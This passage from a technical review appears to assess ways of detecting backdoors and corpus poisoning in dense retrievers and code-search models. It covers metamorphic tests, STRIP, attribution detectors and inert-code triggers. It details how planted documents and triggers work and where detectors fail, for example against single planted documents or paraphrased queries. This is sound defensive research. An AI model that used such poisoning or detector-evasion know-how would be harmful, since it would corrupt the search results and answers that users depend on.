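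A distance of 44.6 points from chance is close to the maximum of 50, but the AUROC could be either 94.6%, with poisoned results less stable than clean ones, or 5.4%, with poisoned results more stable. A defender without labels wouldn't know whether to flag the least stable results or the most stable. Even with the right choice, a threshold that flagged 5% of the 970 clean questions would raise about 49 false alarms, so at most 38% of the warnings would be correct.

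Xu and colleagues also adapted STRIP by joining the first half of each question to the second half of other questions. This version did worse, with distances of 20.6 and 22.3 points. One likely reason is that the trigger is usually lost when it is in the second half of the question.

The cathedral attack would violate a simpler relation, that questions on unrelated subjects shouldn't all have the same first result. When the question contained the trigger, the cathedral article came first in more than 99.7% of searches. A tester could group past questions by the words they contain and look for a document that keeps coming first. This check needs no labels, but it would miss the other attack, which promotes different passages for different questions.

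### Planted documents and a clean model

In corpus poisoning, the attacker adds documents to the collection but does not change the model. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) describes planted passages that closely match particular queries. In the attack it reproduces, the attacker builds the passages from a set of training queries and expects them to work on new queries too. A rewording test can detect less of this poisoning as the passages work better on new wording.

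Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, measured how much damage a few such documents can do. They planted five documents for each of 623 scientific and medical queries. In the simplest version, the documents just repeated the query. On the SciFact collection, this lowered the nDCG@10 of BGE-small, a pre-trained retriever, from 0.713 to 0.269, although the five documents made up 0.1% of the collection. At least one of them reached the top ten for every query. Three older kinds of retriever lost between 40.2% and 61.5% of their scores when the planted documents also contained instructions meant to mislead a language model.

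BGE-small's loss is about what five planted documents at the top of the list would cause. If a query has one relevant document, at rank r, its nDCG is:

1 / log₂(r + 1)

This is 1 for first place and 0.36 for sixth. Multiplying the original score of 0.713 by 0.36 gives 0.26, close to the measured result.

If the five planted documents held the first five places for the source query and both follow-up queries, their ranks would not change. MT4DP would give each of them an HSV of 0, which would lower the query's average score and make the query less likely to be flagged.

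The documents wouldn't have to match every word to stay near the top. Sung and colleagues also planted documents that contained only some of the query's words and tested them on a retriever that combines word matching with a statistical measure of meaning. For SciFact queries with at least eight significant words, documents with two of those words reached the top ten for 39.5% of queries, and documents with four reached it for 89.5%. Replacing one word in a long query would therefore be unlikely to push a document written to match all of it out of the top ten, though it might make more difference to a five-word code search.

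In *Hidden in the Metadata*, Edemacu and Shokri (2026) tested paraphrasing as a defence. Their system uses captioned images to answer questions. They planted one misleading caption for each question, then paraphrased the questions without changing the captions. The table shows how often each of four retrievers found the planted caption.

| Retriever | MultimodalQA, original | MultimodalQA, paraphrased | WebQA, original | WebQA, paraphrased |
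|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 40.4% | 40.9% | 89.1% | 89.3% |
| FLAVA | 38.3% | 38.7% | 89.1% | 90.4% |
| OpenCLIP | 43.5% | 43.0% | 94.1% | 94.2% |
| SigLIP | 86.5% | 86.1% | 11.4% | 11.4% |

Paraphrasing made almost no difference to retrieval. It reduced the share of answers that repeated the false claim by at most 4.5 percentage points.

In Edemacu and Shokri's results, OpenCLIP retrieved the planted caption for 94.1% of the original WebQA questions and 94.2% of the paraphrased ones. They didn't report whether it was retrieved for both versions of each question, which is what a metamorphic test would compare. Similar averages could hide differences between individual questions, but these rates mean that both versions retrieved the caption for at least 88.3% of the questions. For those questions, the two sets of results agree on the planted caption, so a metamorphic test would have little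 to detect.

The same should be true in code search if an attacker publishes a vulnerable function whose names and comments match a common request. The model would be correct to return the function as relevant, and should return it again if the request is reworded.

Other detectors compare the retrieved documents with each other. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that looks for words that strongly influence a language model's answer and recur across the documents, because documents planted for the same question tend to support the same false answer. At a balanced setting, it caught about 88% of attacks that planted five documents per question, with a false-positive rate of about 13%.

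The detector can also mistake agreement among genuine documents for poisoning. On 17 questions for which at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer, the false-positive rate rose to 39%. The detector would also be unlikely to catch an attack that used a single planted document, because at the balanced setting it treats a word or phrase as suspicious only if it stands out in at least four of the five retrieved documents.

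### Changing the code and keeping the query

MT4DP deletes code from a snippet only to confirm a trigger that it already suspects. A tester could instead remove the inert code from every top result and check whether the ranking changes. If c′ is the snippet c without its inert code, the relation is:

Rank(q, c′) ≈ Rank(q, c)

Suppose a search for "build a file path" ranks a function containing the logging loop first, with a similarity of 0.80. A program-analysis tool finds that the loop never runs and removes it. If the similarity then falls to 0.55 and the function drops to fourth place, the model was responding to code that does nothing. In a clean model, the similarity might change by only 0.01.

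This test has two advantages over replacing a word in the query. The tester doesn't have to guess the target word, so the test could expose a backdoor that responds to "URI", which isn't among MT4DP's ten words, or one that needs no target word. Removing inert code also preserves the function's behaviour exactly, whereas replacing "file" with "document" only roughly preserves the query's meaning. A clean model's output may still change when the lines are removed, so the test needs a threshold. A function with no inert code can't cause a false alarm.

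Removing inert code would miss triggers that are part of the working code. The table lists changes that could expose other triggers.

| Trigger | Change to the snippet | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Inert code | Remove it | Exposed if the tool recognises that the code has no effect |
| Constant unfolding | Replace 4 × 5 with 20 | Exposed |
| An ending added to a name, as in BADCODE | Rename functions and variables | Hard to interpret, because clean models also depend on names |
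| A rare coding style | Rewrite the code in a common style | Exposed only if the rewriting changes that style |

Ye and colleagues' results show how hard the last change would be. They asked ten language models to rewrite poisoned code in a standard style. Depending on the model, this removed inert-code triggers from 93–100% of the examples, but style triggers from only 48–77%.

They also tried enforcing a single style throughout the training data. The trigger was a `for` loop with its parts in unusual places, and the attack worked 89.1% of the time with 5% of the data poisoned. Enforcing a different arrangement of `for` loops cut this to 7.2%. Enforcing `while` loops left it at 89.0%, even though converting every `for` loop should have removed the trigger. Their tool may not have recognised the unusual loops.

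Enforcing the trigger's style raised the success rate to 99.2%. The same mistake would do less harm in a test of a finished model. Rewriting clean functions in the trigger's style should move them up the ranking for queries containing the target word, and the tester would see that change.

If removing some inert code lowers a snippet's rank, the tester could check whether that code is a planted trigger, again without labels, by adding it to several unrelated functions. If it is a trigger, most of those functions should rank higher for queries that contain the target word. If their ranks don't change, the original drop probably had another cause.

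Similar relations could work for text. Correcting the grammar of an ordinary passage shouldn't change its rank much, but it should lower the rank of the passages that Long and colleagues planted. Removing a sentence that repeats the user's question should lower the rank of some of the documents that Sung and colleagues planted, although it could also lower that of a genuine FAQ page. Editing the article on Pavia Cathedral would reveal little, because it is an ordinary article and the trigger is in the question.
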